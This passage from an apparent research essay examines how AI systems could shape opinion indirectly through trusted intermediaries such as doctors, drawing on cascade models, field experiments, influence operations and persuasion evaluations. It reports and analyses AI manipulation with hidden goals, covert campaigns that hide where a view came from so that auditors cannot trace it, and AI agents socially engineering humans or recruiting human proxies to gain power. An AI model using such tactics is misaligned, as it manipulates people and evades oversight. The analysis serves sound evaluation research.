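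Watts and Dodds simulated the same process in populations of 10,000. They had one person switch, counted how many others followed, and repeated this many times with new networks. In their main example, the average threshold was 0.18. A person with that threshold and five contacts switches once one contact does, since 1/5 is 0.20, but a person with six contacts doesn't, since 1/6 is about 0.17. A large cascade, in which more than 1,000 people switched, required a critical mass of people who would switch after a single contact did and who had enough links among them to spread the change across the network.

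The change couldn't travel far when people had too few contacts. It also died out close to where it began when they had too many, because most people then needed several supporters before they would switch. Between these extremes, almost anyone could start a large cascade. Watts and Dodds defined influentials as the 10% of people who directly influenced the most others. In a network where people influenced three others on average, influentials influenced about twice as many, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds compare this to forest fires, whose size depends on the wind and the dryness of the wood rather than on the spark.

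Watts and Dodds then made influence much more unequal, so that the most influential person in the network directly influenced 119 others instead of 12. Under some conditions, influentials directly influenced only about six times as many people as average but started cascades more than ten times as large. But cascades in these networks were less successful overall, because the people who were easiest to persuade had fewer others to pass the change on to. When they replaced the threshold rule with one in which ideas spread like an infection, with a separate chance of spreading at every contact, influentials started only slightly larger cascades than other people.

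Watts and Dodds emphasise that their models are neither realistic nor exhaustive. The models leave out media personalities, and Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. A busy doctor might talk to that many patients about a vote, which would make the doctor unusually influential by their standards.

These results also concern large cascades. When a change of opinion stops spreading after a step or two, the number of people it reaches depends mainly on how many the first person influences directly. So the doctor could strongly influence his own patients even if he has little chance of changing the whole town's opinion.

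### Choosing whom to inform first

Several field experiments have tested whether it matters who hears something first. Researchers gave information or training to a few people, known as seeds, and measured what happened among everyone else. None of these experiments involved AI, so they are evidence only about the later steps of indirect persuasion, after an intermediary has something to pass on.

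For *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow asked the 24,191 students at 56 New Jersey middle schools to name up to ten schoolmates they chose to spend time with. They called the 10% of students in each school with the most nominations "social referents". These weren't necessarily the most popular students or the ones teachers would have picked. Some were "right smack in the center of student conflicts", according to Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016).

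Half the schools, chosen at random, ran an anti-bullying programme for a year. The researchers invited a representative group of around 25 students at each one to take part, without telling anyone which of them were referents. The students designed posters, ran Instagram campaigns and gave orange wristbands to classmates who helped someone or intervened in a conflict.

Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018), in *Correction*, lowered the estimated fall in reports of conflict from the 30% in the university's headline to 25%. They also noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so there is some doubt about whether the programme reduced conflict at all. Conflict fell most in schools whose groups had the highest proportion of referents, as one would expect if referents had more influence than other students, but that comparison involves only the 28 schools that ran the programme.

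Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, found that asking villagers who was good at spreading news was a cheaper way to choose whom to tell first. In 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, they told three or five households about a free raffle for cash or a mobile phone. Anyone could enter by calling a number, and extra entrants didn't reduce anyone's chance of winning, so nobody had a reason to keep the raffle secret.

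The researchers randomly divided the villages into three groups. In one, randomly chosen households heard about the raffle first. In another, the village elders did, and in the third, it was people whom villagers had named as good spreaders, whom the researchers called gossips. Villages averaged 8.1 calls when random households heard first, 6.9 when elders did, and 11.7 when gossips did. The villages had almost 200 households on average, so even the best method produced calls from only a small share of them.

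A raffle is trivial, so Banerjee and colleagues ran a second experiment on vaccination in 521 villages in Haryana. In some villages, 17 randomly chosen households named people who were good at spreading information. The six people with the most nominations agreed to tell others about monthly vaccination camps and received regular reminders for a year. An average of 23 children came to each camp in these villages, 27% more than the average of about 18 in villages where the researchers had picked the six people at random.

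In other Haryana villages, the researchers asked whom people trusted, or who was both trusted and good at spreading information. Attendance there fell between the levels for random seeds and gossips, and for most vaccines the results weren't clearly different from either. Being trusted and being good at spreading news are evidently different qualities. A talkative hairdresser might tell more people about the vote on stoves than a respected doctor would, but people who heard from the doctor might be more likely to change their minds. The raffle tested only how well someone spreads news, since people needed little persuading to enter.

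The villagers' success is surprising because people generally know little about who is friends with whom. Banerjee and colleagues prove mathematically that villagers don't need to know this. In their model, someone who counts how often they hear news that started with each person will eventually rank those people correctly by how well their place in the network lets them spread information. But the gossips' advantage in the raffle didn't seem to come entirely from their place in the network. Villagers may also have noticed who was charismatic or whom others listened to.

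Another method relies on the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Suppose five people each have only one friend, the same hairdresser. Picking one of the six at random finds the hairdresser one time in six, but then picking one of that person's friends finds her five times in six.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) tested this method with 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. For 22 months, health workers visited selected households to teach them about pregnancy and caring for young children. The researchers randomly varied the share of households that received visits, from none to all. They also varied whether they selected households at random or selected friends of random households. Two years after an initial survey, they questioned people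 throughout the villages on 117 points of knowledge, attitude and practice.

For 34 of the 117 outcomes, choosing friends achieved the same result with fewer visits, reducing the share of households that needed them by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The average reduction was only about 1.5 points when the result was measured among people in unvisited households, who are most like the listeners in indirect persuasion.

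Some effects reached friends of friends. Of the 44 outcomes that concerned practices, such as how to treat a child's diarrhoea, 11 spread detectably to the immediate contacts of visited households and 10 spread to people further away. But the researchers couldn't detect any spread for most practices. Knowledge tended to spread more easily than practices, and what the visited households took up easily also spread more easily to others. These effects followed nearly two years of home visits, which take much more effort than having a model summarise some studies for a doctor.

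Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, review trials that chose the people with the most contacts to spread an idea. In some trials this helped, but in others it did no better than choosing people at random, or did worse. They suggest that the results depend on how a community's ties are distributed. If most ties lead to a few popular people, those people's followers have few ties to one another, so someone who needs encouragement from several contacts may hear from only one.

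One simulation modelled a community of 100 people who had seven contacts on average and an adoption threshold of 15%. The ten people with the most contacts adopted a new behaviour first. Everyone else eventually adopted it when ties were spread randomly, but adoption stopped at slightly more than half the community when a few people held most of the ties.

Hsiao and Christakis then reanalysed an earlier trial in Honduras, in which villagers could exchange tickets for chlorine to purify their water or for multivitamins. In nine villages, the people with the most contacts received the chlorine tickets first. Among these villages, those with more concentrated ties had lower chlorine uptake. Multivitamin uptake didn't show this pattern. The researchers treat chlorine as the product with the higher threshold because fewer people adopted it, but people could have had other reasons to avoid it,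 such as the taste. The difference between the products is only suggestive because the comparison used just nine villages for each.

On this account, the best person to start with depends on what the message asks of people. One conversation may be enough for a resident to learn that wood smoke can worsen asthma. But if supporting the ban would annoy half her neighbors, she may first want to know that several people she likes support it.

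### Creators with large followings

Social media creators reach far more people than a village gossip does, but they don't know most of their followers. The followers may still feel they know the creator, an attachment researchers call parasocial. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether creators could change followers' political views during the 2024 US election campaign.

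The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged everyone except a control group to follow five creators who were new to them. They randomly assigned some participants progressive creators who mainly covered politics. Others got progressive creators who usually covered other subjects and occasionally raised political issues, or creators who avoided politics almost entirely.

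Recommendations alone increased viewing only modestly. The main results therefore come from participants who could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes on the creators' non-political videos. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

Both kinds of progressive creator moved participants' policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with creators who avoided politics. Part of that difference arose because participants who followed the non-political creators became more conservative, probably from spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was popular. The changes were clearest around the election. But in January, participants assigned to progressive creators still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones when they donated money, by about 10 percentage points more than the control group.

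Participants who followed the mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris. None of the creators had a detectable effect on whether people voted, protested or otherwise took part in politics.

The creators who seldom discussed politics changed policy views about as much as the political creators did, with far fewer political videos. Participants rated these creators as more informative and trustworthy than the political ones. A cooking creator might therefore be a better intermediary for the stove ban than a political commentator, at least among followers who dislike being lectured.

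The experiment also came fairly close to testing the later steps of indirect persuasion, because an organisation supplied themes that some of the creators presented to their followers in their own style. The 20 creators who seldom discussed politics were all fellows of a programme called the Better Internet Initiative, and each made around ten videos for it on subjects such as climate change and public health. Another group of participants received the programme's messages directly by text and email, which generally had less effect than following the creators. But the quizzes gave participants a reason to watch the creators closely, while nobody paid the other group to read the emails, so the difference may reflect attention as well as trust.

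Followers who choose a creator may be more attached, and easier to influence, than people who are paid to watch. But Chmel and colleagues mention a month-long experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes. Chmel and colleagues also measured only the followers' own views and behaviour, so their results don't show whether any followers persuaded a friend.

### A few doctors or many neighbours

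The total effect of persuading one doctor depends on how many others each persuaded person then persuades. Suppose the doctor persuades 20 patients, and everyone persuaded after him persuades another 0.2 people on average. The 20 patients persuade 4 people, those 4 persuade 0.8, and the total approaches 20/(1 − 0.2), or 25. The later conversations would add only 5 people to the 20 the doctor persuaded himself. If each person persuaded 0.5 others instead, the total would be 40. The idea would keep spreading until there was nobody new to persuade only if the average reached 1.

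The field experiments suggest that an idea usually stops spreading much sooner. The raffle in Karnataka was free and easy to explain, yet it drew fewer than a dozen calls per village on average. A slanted view of the stove ban would be harder to pass on than news of a prize, and it would lose detail with every retelling. Most of the influence an AI gained through the doctor would probably be on people he spoke to himself. Choosing a different doctor might spread the view much further or hardly any further, depending on the town and on whether people needed to hear it more than once.

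Many ordinary users could together have as much influence as a few prominent ones. Suppose ten doctors ask a model about the ban and each discusses it with 40 patients, while 400 other residents ask the same model and each mentions it to two friends. The doctors have 400 conversations and the other residents have 800, so a conversation with a doctor would need to be twice as persuasive for the two groups to have the same effect. Nobody would have to identify or recruit the other residents, because they already use the model.

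Having many intermediaries would matter even more if people had thresholds. When each resident around the green had four contacts and the same threshold, no single person could start a cascade, not even the doctor, but if the AI convinced any two of the seven, the other five followed. In a real town, someone who wouldn't change her mind for one person might change it after hearing the same view from her doctor, a colleague and her sister, without knowing that all three had asked the same model.

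## When an AI system would gain from using intermediaries

Suppose a campaign wants a whole region to vote for the stove ban. It could invite residents to talk to a chatbot that argues for the ban. Or it could rely on doctors who already consult a model, and let them talk to the residents. Two products give a rough comparison:

direct influence = people invited × share who engage × effect on each

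indirect influence = intermediaries in contact × share who adopt the view × share who pass it on × listeners each × effect on each listener

Each product is the total number of points people move on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented. The campaign invites 100,000 residents, 1% of them talk to the chatbot, and each of those moves 10 points towards the ban, for a total of 10,000 points. Alternatively, 1,000 doctors consult a model that leans towards the ban. Of these, 60% adopt its view, 30% of those pass it on to 50 patients each, and each patient moves 1 point, for a total of 9,000 points.

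With these numbers, direct persuasion wins narrowly. The doctors would match it if each one who passed the view on told about 56 patients.

For each person contacted, though, doctors do much better. A doctor who consults the model produces 9 points on average and an invitation produces 0.1, so one doctor is worth 90 invitations. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, and their figures imply a cost of about 2 cents for each person who saw the offer. At that price, 90 invitations cost about $2, so invitations are the better buy if reaching a doctor costs more than that. A visit from a drug company's representative costs far more. But a doctor who already uses the model costs its developer almost nothing extra. The indirect route therefore suits whoever controls a widely used model better than a campaign that has to pay to reach doctors.

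### Which numbers decide the result

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others fixed. Most of these values are invented too, although experiments have produced figures close to some of them.

| Factor | In the example | Lower value | Total (points) | Higher value | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: share who engage | 1% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Direct: effect on each | 10 points | 5 points | 5,000 | 13 points | 13,000 |
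| Indirect: share who adopt | 60% | 30% | 4,500 | 90% | 13,500 |
| Indirect: share who pass it on | 30% | 5% | 1,500 | 80% | 24,000 |
| Indirect: listeners each | 50 | 5 | 900 | 200 | 36,000 |
| Indirect: effect on each listener | 1 point | 0.1 points | 900 | 3 points | 27,000 |

Of the four indirect factors, adoption has the best evidence but affects the total least. Even if every doctor adopted the model's view, the total would rise only to 15,000. Each of the other three can change the total more than tenfold, and nobody has measured any of them for a view that came from an AI in ordinary use.

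The evidence is mixed on whether people pass on a view they got from an AI. Most of the analysts in the farming trial repeated their agent's reasons when researchers asked them to explain themselves, but people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory were rarely more willing to post about it. A doctor whose patient asks about the vote is more like the analysts, who were also asked, so 30% seems low for patients who ask and high for those who don't.

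The effect on each listener is the hardest to guess. Pass-through is the average change in a listener divided by the average change in the intermediary, so if adopting the view moved the doctors by 10 points and their patients then moved by 1 point, pass-through is 0.1. In Carlson's experiment with news about the economy, retold messages had no detectable effect on opinion, so pass-through could be zero. A trusted doctor answering questions in person might change opinions considerably more than those written messages from strangers did.

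The averages can also mislead. Suppose half the doctors would each reach 90 patients and the other half 10, still an average of 50. If the well-connected doctors pass the view on 50% of the time and the others 10%, the total rises from 9,000 to 13,800. If those rates are reversed, perhaps because busy doctors have no time to discuss votes, the total falls to 4,200. The average rate is 30% in both cases. An experiment that measured each factor in a separate group of people would not show whether doctors who reach more patients pass the view on more or less often.

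The indirect product also leaves out the change in the doctors' own views, because that is direct persuasion. A campaign that only wanted votes would count it. If 600 doctors moved by 10 points each, they would add 6,000 points, bringing the route through doctors to 15,000 points, compared with 10,000 for the direct route. The break-even number of listeners would fall from 56 to about 22. Later conversations matter less to the comparison, since residents who talk to a chatbot have friends too. If people influenced their friends in proportion to how far their own views had moved, both totals would grow by the same proportion. But if someone who had moved 1 point influenced friends as much as someone who had moved 10, the route through doctors would gain more, because it changes the views of nine times as many residents.

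Finally, equal total shifts in opinion may have different consequences, depending on how they are spread across people. The chatbot moves 1,000 people by 10 points each, while the doctors move 9,000 people by 1 point each. If views were spread evenly along the scale, this would make little difference in a vote, because the chatbot would move 100 residents past the midpoint and the doctors 90. But if the aim were to get people to replace their stoves, a 1-point shift might not be enough to make anyone buy a new one.

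### Decisions that only a few people make

An AI system has a different reason to use intermediaries when only a few people decide. Suppose seven health board members, rather than a public vote, will settle the stove question. They would ignore an advertisement for a chatbot, and most may never discuss wood smoke with a model. But they read the doctor's letter and ask their staff for a briefing. If four of the seven rely on the same adviser, that adviser matters more than any number of residents, and the total number of points is irrelevant.

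The discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, applies this to people who oversee AI systems. An AI could try to influence such a person through close allies and constituents as well as directly. The discussion also includes the argument that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because it could earn decision-makers' trust by being useful to them on many subjects and gain influence over what information they see.

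That argument fits the farming trial, in which the agent shaped the analysts' recommendations mostly through earlier technical choices. It also shows why direct influence might still be better. A board member who used the model daily would not need an adviser, and an AI could influence them without losing part of its message along the way. Intermediaries are most useful to an AI when decision-makers don't use AI for the question themselves, or are wary of it when they do.

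### Hiding where a view came from

An operator may also want an intermediary because listeners would reject the real source. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were warned that it was biased against their party, and a foreign government would presumably face much more distrust. A patient who hears the operator's argument from her doctor has no reason to trust it less unless he tells her where he got it.

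Influence is also harder to investigate when its origin is hidden. When a chatbot argues with a million users, its developer has the transcripts, and outside auditors can test the model for a slant. A conversation between a doctor and a patient usually leaves no transcript. If the patient later votes for the ban, she can truthfully say that no AI mentioned it to her. The doctor may not know that the model favoured one side, so questioning him wouldn't reveal much either.

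This is an incentive for a deliberate campaign. A lean that nobody intended benefits from the same secrecy without anyone having sought it.

### What the indirect route costs

An operator who runs a campaign through doctors loses control of the message and feedback on how well it works. The doctors will forget most of the message and may get some of the rest wrong, and the operator can't correct them. An operator using a chatbot can try two arguments on thousands of users, see which works better and change the instructions the same day. Testing arguments through doctors would require surveying their patients, and the operator would still struggle to tell which patients had heard which argument.

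Delay can also reduce the number of people intermediaries reach in time. If a doctor would discuss the ban with 50 patients over ten months but the vote is in two, only about 10 of them hear before it, and the total in the example falls from 9,000 to 1,800. A chatbot can talk to everyone who accepts an invitation, even on the evening before the vote. But most of the effect of a conversation with an AI wears off within months, so a doctor's conversation with a patient a week before the vote may influence the result more than a chatbot's conversation with a resident in the spring.

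In the product, doctors who don't adopt the model's view have no effect, but some will disagree with the model and say so. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 find the model's case so slanted that they warn 50 patients each, and each warning moves a patient 1 point against the ban. These warnings subtract 5,000 points and leave 4,000.

Others may disclose that they used an AI. This needn't hurt, since an AI's agreement helped the doctor's credibility in the Penn State experiment. Exposure of a covert campaign would be far more damaging. If each of the 1,000 doctors independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting the campaign and going public, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. A campaign that needs secrecy therefore has a reason to use few intermediaries, even though, judging by the products alone, it should use as many as possible.

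### Human operators and unwitting helpers

Human operators already use trusted people to spread messages, and some of them use AI in the process. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which they presented as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. They used the fake name Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). The centre published more than 60 articles.

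The researchers seem to have acted in good faith. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that they "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what they published was their own original research, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors, so the researchers were not passing on an AI's view. The case is evidence that operators value people who do real work without knowing whom they serve, but it doesn't show that a model persuaded any of the researchers.

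The same campaign's most successful story passed through several intermediaries. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

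This story stayed intact as people retold it because it was short, vivid and partly true. An event featuring Bandera had taken place, and a journalist who checked would have confirmed that part. The false part was the impression that Ukrainians or their supporters had arranged it. The politician's response shows how far the story spread, but it doesn't show that the story changed the politician's mind, because a far-right Polish politician may well have already held that view of Bandera's admirers.

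OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5 on its six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, the highest rating of any operation it had reported disrupting, according to Lautman. This weakens Tadepalli's argument from the low scores in OpenAI's first report, because Dark Clark reached real audiences with the help of schools and news outlets. The rating calls for some caution, since the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with, but OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the school events had appeared.

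An Iranian campaign in the same report used editors as intermediaries. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to small and midsize publications. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted few likes, views or replies. Antoniuk doesn't report how many people read the articles or whether they changed anyone's opinion. Because readers saw text that ChatGPT had helped to write, any persuasion was somewhere between direct and indirect. The editors gave the articles an audience and perhaps some of their outlets' credibility.

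The editors needed little persuading because they were getting free articles. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most persuasion works this way. The persuader looks for an action that serves both sides, then truthfully shows the other person how they would benefit. Binder thinks AI could become superhumanly good at finding such actions. An AI that wanted doctors to repeat its case for the stove ban might offer them a leaflet that saves them ten minutes of explanation, which could give them good reason to use it whatever they thought of the ban.

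Borrowing people's names without their cooperation seems to work less well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, writes that the institute listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, and that its posts reached few people. The experts' names made the institute look respectable, but the experts didn't tell anyone about its articles. Comparing two operations with different aims provides only weak evidence, but the pattern fits what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public in 2024. He said that AI could produce the content, but operators would still struggle without a seemingly credible way to get it to people.

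OpenAI found that both of the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. People decided which schools, editors and researchers to approach. The campaigns are therefore evidence that using intermediaries appeals to human operators, but they don't show whether an AI model would choose to do it.

### Users who spread an AI's messages

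In another set of cases, no operator seems to have planned anything. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) examined hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners had begun to post on behalf of a chatbot persona. Most cases began with ChatGPT 4o in the spring of 2025. A user would announce that their AI had "awakened" and share a long manifesto it had written, often about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. Many then set up forums or websites to spread the same ideas. In some cases, the AI eventually wrote all of the user's posts and comments.

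Users also shared what Lopez calls seeds, prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and found that about half worked. Seeds can spread a persona without the user persuading anyone, since a reader only has to be curious enough to paste one. Some personas' texts also had the stated purpose of getting into the training data of future models.

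These users did far more for an AI than mention its view to a friend, and many had shown no previous interest in such projects. But most of what they passed on was the AI's own text, so if it convinced a reader, the AI would have persuaded that reader directly, with a human only distributing the text. The users' standing with readers also didn't seem to help much. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut the posts down, which is partly why the users started their own forums.

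Lopez stresses that the personas, like biological parasites, needn't intend anything for the comparison to hold. A reply to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests a simpler explanation, that users acted out of "misguided altruism" because they believed they were helping sentient beings in a precarious position. Either account could explain why people posted the manifestos without assuming that the model had a plan. The parasite comparison is mostly descriptive so far, and *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, usefully asks what it would predict.

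Lopez's cases show that an AI's ideas can spread through its users without anybody choosing those users as intermediaries. Because Lopez searched for these cases, they can't show how common the pattern was or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

AI agents have also tried to influence people without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the incident as "socially engineering humans". But no published case shows a model choosing to persuade an audience through people the audience trusts. Researchers could test for this by letting a model choose whom to talk to.

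### Movements and key people

Linch worries less about what AI can do in one conversation than about what it could do with relationships, institutions and movements. Linch's examples of superhuman persuasion are AIs substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Muhammad at founding a religious movement. Politicians and religious founders owe much of their influence to followers who recruit other followers. The indirect product above counts only one set of listeners, so it would badly underestimate the influence of an AI that could gain followers in the same way. If each person the AI persuaded went on to persuade more than one other, the number of doctors it started with would hardly matter.

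Linch also includes attempts to change what people think others believe or will do. Suppose a model tells each of a town's doctors that most of their colleagues already support the stove ban. The claim is false when the first doctor hears it. But if doctors dislike disagreeing with their colleagues, each may join the supposed majority, which would make the claim true. The model wouldn't have to convince any of them that the ban was a good idea, but it would have to talk to most of them, and one conversation between two doctors could expose the trick.

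*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, makes a bolder claim about key people, that an AI that wanted power could back a "portfolio of human proxies", helping many ambitious people at once and concentrating on those who made progress. It argues that because dictators such as Lenin rose to power by human ability alone, a more capable adviser should be able to help someone do it again. It describes the leaders of AI companies as the most obvious early targets, because their products reach so many people and the leaders already expect AI to turn out well.

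The essay also gives a friend's opposing view that power is something like an efficient market. On this view, competitors watch for anyone gaining an unusual advantage and push back, and people adapt to new tricks in a way that software doesn't. The essay replies that revolutions have succeeded anyway, particularly in a crisis. That is true, but most people who try to seize power fail, and a list of successes can't show how much good advice would improve the odds. A comment on the essay adds that evolution has probably shaped human minds far more for persuasion than for mathematics, which would make humans harder to surpass at persuasion.

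Tadepalli and Simon are sceptical because it is hard to get people's attention and change settled opinions outside experiments. Much of their argument concerns direct persuasion. Tadepalli, for example, doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for chip sales to China changed anyone's mind, since nobody has a reason to believe an unknown account. A well-known security analyst who had adopted the same view from a model would have a much better chance. Looking for a late swing in election results would also miss the effect of a model's lean if it influenced doctors or journalists gradually and outside any campaign. The sceptics' evidence is therefore a reason to worry less about chatbots that approach strangers, but their explanation for it is a reason to expect more influence through people who already have an audience.

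But Simon's point about settled opinions also applies to intermediaries, often more strongly, because a person whom others consult on a subject has usually thought about it. Linch's own evidence also counts against strong indirect persuasion today. People in persuasion-heavy industries use language models about as much as other white-collar workers do, while software engineers use them far more. Lobbyists, diplomats and public relations firms are paid to win over people who influence others. If current models were as good at this kind of persuasion as they are at programming, we would expect these professions to use them more.

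Linch's worry, however, is about later systems, and it has eased slightly. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research. After that point, an AI might have easier ways to achieve its goals.

An AI that tried to recruit proxies would need people who were both easy to win over and influential, but such people may be rare. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites users who have reorganised their lives around a chatbot as proof that AI can already find willing helpers, but accepts that these users are probably more likely than average to be mentally ill. Lopez likewise lists mental illness, heavy drug use and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors of this behaviour. A doctor whom a whole town trusts would be a more useful proxy, but he would risk that trust by posting manifestos for an AI. The AI would be more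 likely to persuade him if it asked for very little, such as a favourable sentence about wood-burning stoves.

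## What current persuasion evaluations measure and miss

AI companies and governments test whether models can influence people, but their tests rarely measure whether that influence spreads beyond the person who talks to the model. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen describes five kinds of evaluation. The table lists them roughly from simplest to most demanding.

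| Evaluation | Whose behaviour it records | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | The model's | Whenever researchers run a fixed set of requests | Whether the model agrees to influence someone in an unacceptable way |
| Automated conversation | The model's, with a simulated user | Over several turns, as often as researchers like | Whether and when the model uses persuasive tactics |
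| Red teaming | The model's, while experts try to make it misbehave | During a testing period, usually before release | What the experts can get it to do |
| Usage monitoring | Real users' and the model's | After release | What both write in their conversations |
| Randomised trial | Recruited participants' | Around an arranged conversation, sometimes over weeks | Changes in beliefs, feelings or actions compared with a control group |

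Refusal benchmarks and automated conversations are the most common evaluations because researchers can cheaply repeat them for every new model. The PersuSafety benchmark, for example, tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. But a model could refuse to write a dishonest leaflet about the stove ban and still give the doctor a one-sided summary when he asked for help with the studies.

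Automated tests also can't show whether a person would be convinced. Gausen calls randomised trials the "gold standard" for measuring this, because the effect of an argument depends on who hears it, what they already think and how often they hear it. In one of the institute's trials, 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month. They sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, which a test with simulated users could not have revealed.

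Usage monitoring is the only one of the five that could detect an intermediary. If the doctor asks a model to turn its summary into a leaflet for his patients, the chat log records the request. It doesn't record what he tells patients himself, or whether the leaflet or the conversation changed any patient's mind.

Evaluations leave out listeners partly because of how researchers define persuasion. Gausen defines it as a model's ability to "directly convince users" to adopt beliefs or take actions. Under that definition, the model could not have persuaded the resident who hears about the ban from her doctor.

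### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, measured both what a model did and how people responded. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in three subject areas with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

- In public policy, participants considered a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus of about $3 to a campaigning organisation.
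- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 or so between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small bonus in the same way.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

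The researchers had invented the organisations, funds and supplements, so nobody could come to real harm.

About a third of the participants read slanted information cards. Another third talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent facts.

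A second language model checked the first model's replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions.

Yet on policy, the model told to manipulate was not detectably better at changing people's views than the model without those instructions. Both versions did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign petitions, but not at getting them to donate. In finance, the instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening existing beliefs, but not at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, the version told to manipulate reversed more beliefs than the other version or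 the cards, and the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups. These are correlations, though, and a model may appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

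The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, possibly in part because the health cards, which looked like focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive themselves. Indian participants were more willing than the others to act on their views about health and policy, even though the model strengthened their beliefs less. A test of one model with American volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to its effects on Indian doctors, and an even poorer guide to its indirect effects on their patients.

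The study counts how many people strengthened their initial belief or crossed the midpoint of the scale from 0 to 100, but doesn't report how far people moved on average. Someone who moved from 48 to 52 counts as having reversed their belief, while someone who moved from 10 to 45 doesn't. The results are reported as odds ratios. If 30 out of 100 people reversed their belief after talking to the model and 20 out of 100 did so after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be (30/70) / (20/80), or about 1.7. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model has an effect, but we can't use it to calculate pass-through, which requires the average change in belief among the people who talked to the AI.

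Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers conversations between two parties and only partly addresses influence on groups or society. It also leaves out people who use a model to write manipulative material for others.

### Influence without instructions

Even the 8.8% doesn't measure a model's propensity, meaning how often it tries to influence people without being told to, because both versions had a goal to pursue. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied models without such a goal. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Language models also played the users, who responded in 15 ways, such as arguing, venting or asking for advice. For comparison, the researchers told the models in some conversations to be as persuasive as possible.

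The researchers had a language model look for 40 persuasive techniques in AI replies to Reddit posts, and it found at least one in all but three of 7,657 replies. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the replies, and framing (presenting information from a particular angle) appeared in 34%. Only 63% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts used any of the techniques. The human commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

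These figures can't be compared directly with the 8.8% because the two studies counted different things. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics, while Poungpeth and colleagues also counted logical arguments and encouragement. It would be hard to answer a question about wood smoke helpfully without using either. Longer replies also offer more opportunities to use a technique. The audit shows that models routinely argue for things in ordinary conversations. It doesn't show that they favour one side of a dispute, and it didn't measure anyone's views.

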